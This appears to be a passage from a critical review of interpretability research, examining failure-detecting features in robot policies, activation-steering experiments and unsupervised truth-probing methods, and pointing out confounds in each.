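| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

None of these thresholds would work well in practice. At the lowest, the alarm interrupts nearly two thirds of the attempts that would have succeeded, and at the highest, it does not go off before the point of no return in two thirds of the failures. The point of no return is also approximate, because all four continuations from a state with a 25% chance of recovery will still fail about 32% of the time. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79), so it is again hard to rule out that the predictor mainly recognises the task.

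### What the robot's features seem to represent

To find features associated with failure, Rogers and colleagues counted the successes among the 30 rollouts in which each feature was most active. Four features had only one success each. For three of them, all 30 rollouts were attempts at the moka-pot task. Thirty random attempts at that task would include about 26 failures anyway, so a feature that simply responded to the pots would have almost as few successes. Random attempts would produce at least 29 failures about 3% of the time, which isn't remarkable for features chosen from a dictionary of 2,048.

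The fourth, feature 480, is more interesting because its top rollouts came from four tasks. It becomes active when the robot has stalled near the object, for example when the gripper touches a moka pot but never moves it, and it stays active afterwards. Feature 1578, which is associated with success, is active when the robot carries an object to a basket, and 28 of its top 30 rollouts succeeded. But a robot carrying the right object to the right place has already done most of the task, so the feature could predict success very well without helping to cause it.

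The ranking is also biased towards long rollouts. It uses each feature's highest 40-step average in a rollout, and a 520-step failure contains 13 separate 40-step stretches, while a 260-step success contains only six. A feature that fluctuated at random would therefore tend to reach higher peaks in failures. Counting only the first 260 steps of every rollout would reduce this bias, as would comparing attempts at the same task.

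A vision-language model wrote descriptions of the features from video clips, and a second test checked whether those descriptions could identify other clips in which the feature was active. Across 12 combinations of feature and task, the average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when descriptions were swapped between features. The description of one failure feature ("open gripper approaching the not-yet-grasped middle moka pot") scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Rogers and colleagues sensibly treat each description as a hypothesis.

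### Detecting a failure under way

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, were stricter about naming features. They chose a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and used the simulator to record when each was true. They kept a feature's name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active on new attempts. However, the feature needed to be active in only 5% of the cases where its concept was true.

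They tested three models. OpenVLA attempted 30 simulated tasks from 20 starting states each, and LingBot-VLA ran 200 episodes on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The third model, $\pi_{0.5}$, made 400 simulated attempts at four tasks, of which 120 failed, and the group recorded another 78 failures. It also controlled a real arm for 41 attempts, 25 of them failures. The alarm uses each named feature's current state, its recent averages and how often it switches on and off. Here are the AUROCs for whole episodes, next to those of a monitor that uses all the activations:

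| Model and tasks | Named features | All activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

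The near-perfect scores come from simulations in which a failed attempt runs to the step limit, so its length alone could identify it as a failure. For LingBot-VLA, Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames, where length has no predictive value, and the results were far weaker. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because most of the pot failures happened after both arms had grasped the pot, which was after the scored frames. On the real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt within about two seconds, which left little of the failure to detect. The intervals for all four of these scores include chance.

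A separate check gives better evidence that the alarm does more than measure elapsed time. A rule that goes off when an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones did so 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the named features took 10 to 28. In the $\pi_{0.5}$ simulations, the features caught 99% of failures, a median of 10 steps after the failure began. So this method mostly detects failures in progress, while Rogers and colleagues tried to predict them. The definition of when a failure begins also involves time. Unless the robot drops the object first, the failure begins at the step by which 90% of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached. The alarm was therefore trained partly on frames in which the robot was late by definition.

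The named features make it possible to describe a failure by what was active inside the model. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, a video can't show whether the robot misjudged the distance or decided to close too early. Ahmed and colleagues report an early decision to close if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" isn't. This distinction is useful, but "gripper near bowl" may be inactive only because the feature misses most cases in which the gripper is near the bowl, as the 5% rule allows. A language model that turned the features into short diagnoses named the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

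Like Rogers and colleagues, the group trained its alarm on successes and failures, and doesn't describe pairing them by task or starting state. It tested names and alarms on starting states it hadn't used for training, and for OpenVLA also on a new task. These tests show that the alarm isn't tied to particular arrangements of objects, but they can't separate the effects of failure from those of a harder arrangement.

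### Comparing two kinds of failure

Comparing failures with successes will pick up anything associated with failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies state hallucination, in which a robot carries on as if something had happened when it hadn't. For example, it might close its gripper on empty air and then move to the shelf with nothing in it. Lee, Park and colleagues sorted rollouts into successes without state hallucination, failures with it and, as a third group, failures without it.

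For each sparse feature, they took the highest activation in each rollout and averaged it within each group. Let $C$ be the average for successes, $H$ for failures with hallucination and $N$ for other failures. They combine several differences between these averages into a score for how specific a feature is to hallucination, which simplifies to

$$2.5H - N - 1.5C.$$

A feature that is active at strength 1 only during hallucinated failures scores 2.5, and one that is active at the same strength in every failure scores 1.5. The score therefore ranks the hallucination-specific feature higher when both are equally strong, but a general failure feature with strength 2 scores 3 and ranks first. Using $H - N$ alone would give every general failure feature a score of zero, but it would not exclude features that are active in successes.

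The third group improves on a two-way comparison because both kinds of failure share an outcome, but it doesn't remove differences between tasks. If one task involves a small object that the gripper often misses, hallucinated failures will be common in that task, and a feature for the object could score well. Lee, Park and colleagues compare group averages without pairing rollouts by task or starting state. They show that one such feature is active around the moment of hallucination and weak in successful rollouts. A feature for an object that stays in view throughout wouldn't show that pattern, but a feature for the empty gripper could.

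### Two outcomes from the same state

Timing can sometimes separate a cause from a result. If a feature becomes active before the gripper misses the object, the miss can't have activated it. Feature 480 fails this test because it rises as the robot stalls. Even an early rise would be hard to interpret, because the feature might be responding to a smaller slip that nobody labelled.

Rogers and colleagues have better data for comparing successes with failures than the data used in any of the robot comparisons. While looking for the point of no return, they ran 3,509 continuations from 838 saved states. When some continuations from a state succeeded and others failed, they all started with the same task, arrangement of objects and time remaining, so differences in their features can't be due to a harder task or a later start. The group used the continuations only to estimate the chance of recovery.

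Even these pairs couldn't show what a feature does. OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction, so its activations are identical in both continuations until a random choice of action separates them. Two solutions to one maths question likewise have identical activations until a random choice of word separates them. A feature that differs afterwards may pass the effect of that choice on to later actions or words, or it may only register what has already happened, and the recordings can look the same in both cases.

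## Experiments that change activations

Researchers can test whether a feature contributes to success or failure by changing the activations. If they add a vector to a robot's activations, keep everything else the same, and the robot completes more tasks, adding the vector caused the improvement.

Changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations doesn't establish what the vector represents. Suppose researchers subtract the activations in failed attempts from those in successful ones, call the result "careful planning" and find that adding it raises an agent's score. The agent may have scored higher because it planned more carefully, or because it stopped repeating itself or wrote shorter messages.

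### Hiding the cheese from a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, steered a network that guides a mouse through a maze. Another group had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

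To make a contrast pair, they took a maze with the mouse at its starting square and removed the cheese from one of two copies. They recorded the activation $h$ about halfway through the network, where a layer produces 32,768 numbers, and computed a "cheese vector":

$$v = h(\text{cheese, start}) - h(\text{no cheese, start}).$$

They then subtracted $v$ at every step the mouse took. This tests nothing at the starting square, because subtracting $v$ from the activation with cheese gives the activation without cheese by definition. The group's original blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), illustrates the calculation with a layer of two numbers. If the activation is (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector is (1, 1). Once the mouse has moved, the activation might be (4, 1). Subtracting the vector then gives (3, 0), which need not match the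 activation for any maze without cheese.

The group tested 100 mazes at the square where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. Subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of a step towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse move incoherently, so subtracting the vector didn't just damage the network.

The blog post suggests that this vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular place. If it represented the agent's desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often, which it didn't. Under the blog post's explanation, subtracting the vector hides the cheese, while adding it changes little because the network already detects the cheese. A vector from one maze should then work in another only when the cheese is in about the same place, and the group found this. But if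 subtracting the vector only hid the cheese, the mouse would behave exactly as it does in a maze without any. It only sometimes did, so this explanation is incomplete.

A second vector came from comparing a maze with a version redrawn so that the mouse could get further up into the top-right corner. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. The printed formula subtracts in the wrong direction for this result, apparently a misprint. It also removes the cheese from one of the mazes, so unless that is a misprint too, the mazes differ in two ways. The vector may change which paths the network detects rather than how strongly it favours the corner.

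Swapping activations between mazes provided a better test of what the activations mean. Mini and colleagues had identified 11 channels (grids of activations that cover the maze) that seemed to follow the cheese, and they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes. When it was in a different place, the move changed in 40%. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the location of the cheese, though they seem to carry something else as well, since some moves changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

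Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese there worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. The follow-up study *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found no channels that specialised in a single target, but adding the same number to every activation in a channel could still redirect the agent completely.

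### Amplifying chess concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues used an intervention to check whether vectors for named chess concepts affect AlphaZero's moves. For each theme in the Strategic Test Suite, they replaced the activation $z$ in a puzzle with

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z+\alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v,$$

where $v$ is the theme's vector. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the original activation to replace, and $\beta$ controls the length of the replacement. They counted how often the network's top move, without any search, was one of the accepted solutions. They did this at layers 18, 19 and 23.

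Amplifying a concept could improve the network's score on that concept's puzzles. The improvement was larger for vectors that ranked more new pairs correctly in the earlier test. This link is informative because a vector could pass the ranking test even if the network never used its direction to choose a move.

The result is harder to interpret because the added vector is so small. Cross-validation gave 0.01 as the best overall value of $\beta$. With this value and $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula halves the original activation and adds a vector only 0.5% as long as the original. Most of the change is therefore shrinkage, which could affect the network's moves by itself, because any constants that later layers add would be larger relative to the activation. The addition could still matter because the vectors are sparse. If a vector had all its weight on one of 16,384 neurons, the addition would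 slightly exceed a typical neuron's halved activation.

Running the same shrinkage without a vector would show how much the concept contributes. The comparison between better and worse vectors partly controls for the shrinkage, which is the same for both. But the better and worse vectors belong to different themes, and performance may be easier to improve on some themes' puzzles than on others. The experiment also used only named concepts, so it can't show whether the unnamed ones affect AlphaZero's play.

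### Steering agents with past attempts

A vector from one set of tasks may be useless for another, as the cheese vector was when the cheese moved. *Neural Procedural Memory* (June 2026) therefore builds a new vector for each task from the agent's experience with similar tasks. For every past task, it stores activations for contrasting successful attempts with failed ones, and good steps with bad ones within a failed attempt.

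When a new task arrives, the system finds the eight tasks in its records with the most similar descriptions. If successful attempts at those tasks were on average more than 1.5 times as long as is typical for the benchmark, it compares good and bad steps, because long tasks often fail through local errors such as loops. Otherwise it compares whole attempts. It pools the stored pairs, takes their first principal component as the vector and adds it at three layers for every token the agent writes. It sets the strength to the largest value that keeps the next-token probabilities close to the original ones.

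The paper tested this on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and movement around a grid (BabyAI). The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, combining the success rate for ALFWorld with average rewards for the others.

| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.60 | 28.14 | 30.63 |
| Fixed vector, contrastive activation addition | 18.58 | 16.84 | 22.79 |
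| Fixed vector, "Mass-Mean" | 24.71 | 26.04 | 31.89 |
| Retrieved vector | 28.87 | 31.39 | 36.32 |
| Written workflows | 32.68 | 34.23 | 37.90 |
| Retrieved vector and workflows | 34.47 | 37.60 | 41.89 |

Both fixed vectors are mean differences over the whole dataset. The first, which follows the method of Panickssery and colleagues, lowered the average for all three models, while the second raised it for two. The paper attributes the advantage of the retrieved vectors to the choice of relevant tasks. But the retrieval method also uses a principal component, adjusts the vector's strength and switches between contrasts, and any of these could have helped. Strength is a plausible factor because the first fixed vector raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on ALFWorld from 39.55% to 47.01% but cut its WebShop reward from 46.25 to 20.66. Using eight random past tasks with the same settings would isolate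 the effect of retrieval.

About three quarters of the two Qwen models' gains come from ALFWorld. The ALFWorld percentages fit a test set of 134 tasks, so steering raised the number of solved tasks from 53 to 76 for Qwen3-8B, from 41 to 54 for Qwen3-4B and from 32 to 42 for MiniCPM3-4B. If we treat the results with and without steering as independent samples, these gains are about 2.9, 1.7 and 1.4 standard errors. Only the Qwen3-8B gain would be convincing alone, although all three models improved.

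Written workflows, which describe the steps for similar tasks, did better on average than steering alone for every model. Combining the two did best. Steering keeps these instructions out of the agent's prompt but takes about as long to start. Building the vector, choosing its strength and reading the shorter prompt took about 293 milliseconds, compared with about 294 for retrieving and reading written instructions.

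The number of pairs in the pool changed what the vector contained. The paper measured this with a sparse dictionary of 16 features, three of which were never active, and had a language model label the rest. As the pool grew, the vector's components for general habits, such as exploring and making redundant observations, kept growing. Components for placing objects, searching systematically and not stopping too early peaked at a moderate pool size and then declined. This fits the idea that a small pool leaves too much noise, while a large one mixes tasks that need different behaviour. This analysis did not measure the agent's performance.

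Another analysis raises doubts about what the vectors represent. Vectors computed by comparing good and bad steps were similar across tasks that involved the same object, such as a desk lamp. The paper concludes that correcting local errors depends on the properties of the object. Alternatively, the good steps may have mentioned the lamp more often than the bad ones, in which case the vector partly acted as a reminder of the lamp. Computing the vector from good and bad steps that mention the object equally often would help distinguish these explanations.

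### Conceptors

Adding a vector pushes every activation in the same direction. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, instead multiplied a robot policy's activations by a matrix called a conceptor, which keeps directions with high variance and weakens the others. They applied it in the part of the model that produces the robot's movements.

To build a conceptor, they collected activations at one layer, subtracted their mean and calculated the covariance matrix $R$, which records how much the activations vary in every direction. The conceptor is

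$$C=R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a setting called the aperture. Along a principal direction with variance $\lambda$, the conceptor multiplies the activation by $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha^{-2})$. With $\alpha=1$, a variance of 9 gives 0.9 and a variance of 1/9 gives 0.1. A larger aperture keeps more directions.

They built one conceptor from successful rollouts, $C^{+}$, and another from failed ones, $C^{-}$, and combined them with two operations:

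$$\neg C=I-C,\qquad A\wedge B=(A^{-1}+B^{-1}-I)^{-1}.$$

NOT ($\neg$) swaps which directions a conceptor keeps and which it weakens. AND ($\wedge$) keeps only directions that both conceptors keep. The steering conceptor, $C^{+}\wedge\neg C^{-}$, should therefore keep directions that vary a lot in successes but not in failures.

Suppose a direction scores 0.9 in successes and 0.1 in failures. NOT turns the failure score into 0.9, and AND gives $1/(1/0.9+1/0.9-1)$, or about 0.82. If the direction instead scores 0.9 in both, NOT turns the failure score into 0.1, and AND gives $1/(1/0.9+1/0.1-1)$, or about 0.10. The steering conceptor keeps most of a direction that scores high only in successes and removes most of one that scores high in both.

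Applying this at full strength could disrupt the policy, so Miao and colleagues mixed it with the original activation:

$$h'=\bigl((1-\beta)I+\beta C_{\text{steer}}\bigr)h.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the direction that scored 0.82 keeps 91% of its strength and the direction that scored 0.10 keeps 55%. The method favours success-related directions by weakening the others more, and it never makes any direction stronger than it was originally.

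A conceptor can also miss an obvious difference between success and failure. Suppose activations along some direction average +1 in successes and −1 in failures, with the same spread around each average. The mean difference finds this direction, but the conceptors for success and failure are identical because both calculations subtract the mean first. Even if the direction were known, a conceptor could only multiply activations along it by a positive number, which can't turn −1 into +1.

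The method is better suited to something that varies a lot in successes and little in failures, such as the position of an object the robot picks up. But the object moves because the robot has already grasped it, so a conceptor can capture a result of success, just as the failure features of Rogers and colleagues can reflect a robot that has already stalled.

### Robots steered towards success

Miao and colleagues tested four robot policies on three simulated benchmarks. For each task, they used 15 rollouts to fit the conceptors and choose the settings, and 30 others with new arrangements of objects for testing. The table gives average success rates. "Fixed vector" is the mean difference, and "sparse features" adds a vector from a sparse autoencoder. The success-only variant uses $C^{+}$ without the failures. Most of these policies produce an action by refining random noise in steps, and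 the "per step" version fits a separate conceptor to each step.

| Benchmark and policy | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Sparse features | COAST | COAST, per step | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| LIBERO-10, $\pi_0$-FAST | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| MetaWorld, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
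| MetaWorld, $\pi_0$-FAST | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RoboCasa, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RoboCasa, Diffusion Policy | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The second row covers the nine tasks on which the policy sometimes failed, and the MetaWorld rows cover ten tasks. The paper's text gives lower MetaWorld averages (rising from 0.57 to 0.82 for $\pi_{0.5}$), perhaps because they include more tasks, but the gain is the same.

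COAST improved every average, and the largest gains are far too big to be chance. But the averages are probably less precise than the description of the tests suggests. With 30 test rollouts per task, about half of the individual success rates should be odd multiples of 1/30, such as 0.17 or 0.23. Apart from a fine-tuning comparison, however, the rates for $\pi_{0.5}$ are all multiples of 1/15, allowing for rounding, which suggests 15 test rollouts per task. With 15 rollouts, the gain of 0.37 on LIBERO-10 is still more than six standard errors, but the gain of 0.15 on RoboCasa is only about two.

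The LIBERO and MetaWorld results also come from early checkpoints, because the fully trained models fail too rarely to provide enough failures for comparison. Steering may therefore have recovered abilities that further training would have provided anyway. RoboCasa is more informative about finished models, because the fully trained GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy still fail often there. Their gains were between 0.12 and 0.16.

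The group also tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot, with 15 trials each of opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. Steering raised the average success rate by about 40 percentage points. For the microwave, steering with positive activations from a single successful rollout raised the rate to 46% (about seven of 15 trials). This is impressive for so little data, although those activations could reflect quirks of that one attempt.

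The paper's table only partly supports its conclusion that contrasting successes with failures consistently helps. For $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-10, the success-only conceptor achieved 0.20 of the 0.37 gain, so the failures contributed substantially. For the same policy on RoboCasa, the success-only version did slightly better. For GR00T N1.5 on RoboCasa and $\pi_0$-FAST on MetaWorld, it came between the two contrastive versions. In these last three cases, keeping the directions that vary in successful rollouts works about as well as also using the failures.

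Miao and colleagues also found that steering helped most on tasks where the success and failure conceptors were most alike (a rank correlation of 0.59). They argue that the contrast is most useful there because it isolates a small difference. But consider what happens when the two conceptors are identical. A direction that scores $c$ in both gets a combined score of

$$\frac{c(1-c)}{1-c(1-c)},$$

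which is never more than 1/3. The method then weakens every direction, without using any information about success or failure. Some of the gains could come from this general damping, which might make erratic movements smaller. Randomly relabelling the 15 rollouts as successes and failures, then fitting the conceptors again, would show how much the real labels contribute.

The group reports that conceptors from one task often helped on another, especially when the two tasks' failures varied in similar directions. Some of the reported gains are impossible given the baselines in the main results. For example, the unsteered $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 80% of attempts at a task with soup and cheese, but the group reports that a conceptor from another task added 67 percentage points. The transfer tests may have used a different baseline, but as printed they are weak evidence for a shared direction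 of failure.

### The same vector in two models

The effect of a vector also depends on the network it is added to. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The paper compares Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version trained to reason.

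They ran both models on the same 300 reasoning texts and averaged the activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the average over all such positions to get a vector for each model. Reading the activations early makes the vector less likely to simply represent the word "Wait", which often begins a backtrack. The two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

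Adding either vector to the reasoning model made it write words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often, but adding them to the original model did not. So the original model already had the direction, but only the reasoning model used it to start backtracking. The name "backtracking vector" therefore describes the direction's effect only in the reasoning model.

The name doesn't fit perfectly even in the reasoning model. When Ward and colleagues measured the direction's activity in ordinary text, it was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack and sometimes inactive where it did. They suggest it is one of several signals that can start a backtrack. Adding random noise also increased the use of "Wait", though much less than adding the direction did, so the model may backtrack partly in response to anything unusual in its activations. If so, the direction could represent something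 like doubt or surprise.

### Contrasts within one chain of reasoning

Positive and negative examples match most closely when both come from the same attempt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) did this with chains of thought from LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It used 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations.

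For each question, they let the model reason step by step and saved its activation at every token in one late layer. They then gave it the same question and told it to answer without showing steps. Just before it answered, they replaced its activation with one of the saved ones. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Averaged over the tasks, 17% of LLaMA's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

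Let $c^{+}$ be the average of a question's recovering activations and $c^{-}$ the average of its failed ones. The vector for that question points along

$$c^{+}-\tfrac{1}{2}c^{-}.$$

They rotated the activation before the direct answer to point in this direction, without changing its length, and let the model continue on its own. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
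|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Full chain of thought | 69 | 77 |
| Direction $c^{+}-\tfrac{1}{2}c^{-}$ | 85 | 86 |
| Recovering average only | 80 | 82 |
| Failed average only | 9 | 16 |
| One average direction per task | 46 | 50 |

With the question's own direction, the models wrote only about 19 tokens per answer, compared with 197 and 245 for full chains of thought. As a control, the same kind of intervention with the failed average, which comes from the same question, chain and layer, made the answers much worse. The improvement therefore depends on which activations are averaged. As in some of the robot tests, the positive examples alone produced most of the improvement, and including the failed average as a contrast added only four or five percentage points.

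But the comparison with chain of thought gives the steered model a large advantage, because the labels depend on the correct answer. LLaMA's chains contain 185 activations on average, and the researchers can try to find a successful replacement at each one. They found at least one for 96% of the questions. Averaging the successful replacements should produce a vector that tends to work on the same question, even if it contains nothing more general than the answer.

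If the saved activations made the model pick letters at random on a four-option question, about a quarter of them would produce the right letter by luck, and their average might then represent that letter. The results on true-or-false questions fit this explanation. On a true-or-false task about logical expressions, LLaMA scored 100% with the question's own direction and 7% with the failed average, whereas guessing would score about 50%. The low score could mean that the failed average pushed the model towards the wrong answer, though unreadable answers also count as wrong in the study.

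Arithmetic questions provide better evidence that the direction can start a calculation. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, and the model wrote short steps such as "$21 + $50 = $71" before answering. Part of this gain comes from a general push to show its working despite the instruction not to, because the average direction for the whole task alone raised accuracy to 32%. The rest of the gain seems to depend on the individual question.

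The lack of a shared direction is surprising because a linear probe could distinguish recovering activations from failed ones on new questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. It worked even among activations from the same position in the chain, so it wasn't just detecting how far the reasoning had progressed. Probes trained on one task also worked better than chance on most others. The models therefore have some general signal that an activation will help, but pushing along an average direction doesn't supply the information needed to solve a particular question.

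This limits the practical use of the method, since nobody can label the activations for a new question without knowing its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the prompt alone, but the predicted directions gave about the same accuracy as direct answers.

Repeating the experiment with wrong answers would help show what the original vectors represent. Researchers could choose an incorrect answer to each question, label the activations that make the model give it, and build a vector in the same way. If the new vector produced the chosen wrong answer about as reliably as the original produces the right one, both would mainly represent a selected answer. If it worked much less well, there would be better reason to think the original represents solving the problem.

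## Tests for directions that track something else

Several groups have designed experiments to detect directions that represent something other than the concept they are named after. Some add a distracting feature to the data and check whether a method picks it up. Others retest a strong result after removing likely confounds, or build a task in which they can check every step.

### Truth and other consistent features

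Burns and colleagues found their truth direction with contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method, which means that it needs no labels. Exactly one of the two statements made from each question is true. A probe $p$ gives each statement a probability of being true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. CCS trains the probe to minimise

$$\bigl[p(x^{+})+p(x^{-})-1\bigr]^2+\min\{p(x^{+}),\,p(x^{-})\}^2.$$

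The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The argument for the method is that truth has to meet this condition and few other features in a language model are likely to.

Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. (CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so its reported accuracy is the higher of the two possible choices.) Adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like evidence that CCS detects knowledge stored in a model, regardless of the model's output.

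Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised the objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, where they proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet the condition perfectly. For example, a probe could track whether a review mentions an actor. If it does, the probe gives 1 to the first statement and 0 to the second, and if it doesn't, the probe gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it, so the group also ran experiments.

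In one test, the language model Chinchilla processed film reviews, each paired with two statements, one calling the review positive and the other negative. Researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying sentiment, and in many of its 50 runs it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. Principal component analysis and a simple clustering method also sorted the reviews by this word.

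This result is possible even though both members of a pair end in the same word, because subtraction removes the word's effect only if the effects of the word and the label simply add up. Suppose that changing the label from "negative" to "positive" shifts some coordinate by 3 in prompts that end in "Banana" and by 1 in prompts that end in "Shed". Subtracting the average activation for each label removes the average shift of 2. This leaves a difference of +1 within every "Banana" pair and −1 within every "Shed" pair, so a direction that tracks the added word can look like one that tracks the answer to the question.

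A more realistic version inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction could instead represent whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice.

### Replies to the objection

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed grouping the pairs into clusters and subtracting the averages within each cluster. If the "Banana" pairs form one cluster and the "Shed" pairs another, this removes the shift of 3 from the first and the shift of 1 from the second, so the differences no longer depend on the word. But if the clusters happened to separate questions by their correct answer, subtracting the averages would remove the information about truth.

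They also repeated an experiment in which Alice's opinion is only implied, through examples where she answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company. In the original experiment, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla followed her opinion. In the repeat, on the smaller Mistral-7B, none did, even without the remedy, so this test couldn't show whether the remedy works.

Another reply treats the distracting features as something to detect. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, replaced the trained probe with a calculation that ranks every direction by how strongly it contrasts the pairs. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the score is

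$$-2\sum_i (w\cdot \tilde h_i^{+})(w\cdot \tilde h_i^{-}),$$

where $\tilde h$ is an activation after subtracting the average for its label. The score is high if the two members of each pair fall far apart on opposite sides of zero. If one direction scores much higher than the rest, the pairs probably differ in one main feature. If several score well, they probably don't isolate anything.

This explained why CCS usually scored close to chance on COPA, a set of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect. Two directions stood out in the ranking. The top one followed sentiment, because one option was often more negative than the other, and the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. The ranking is a useful warning, but identifying the two directions took labels and a look at the examples. Even if only one direction had scored high, it might have represented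 something other than truth, such as "Banana".

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same weakness in less artificial data. They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems and added a distracting feature to one solution at random. When that feature was a character agreeing with the solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly every method's answers matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even though the prompt asked for factual correctness.

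Later methods are more accurate than CCS on standard tests. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another, and reports 90.9% on a test of common misconceptions, against 63.0% for CCS. But political leaning is also easy to predict from other examples. Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, and its labels also tracked political leaning. Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases. The objection therefore still applies, because consistency narrows the set of possible features, but the search tends to find the most prominent one that remains.

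### Reasoning mode or task format

Labels don't solve the problem if they are confounded with something else. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have separate internal states for different kinds of reasoning. It used 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for induction, and αNLI (choosing the better explanation of two observations) for abduction. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the labels matched that accuracy ($p < 0.0002$).

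However, each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so a probe trained to identify the benchmark was also 100% accurate. The abductive tasks had two answer options while the others had four, so the number of options alone is enough to get two thirds of the labels right. Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to remove whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. A new probe on what remained was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

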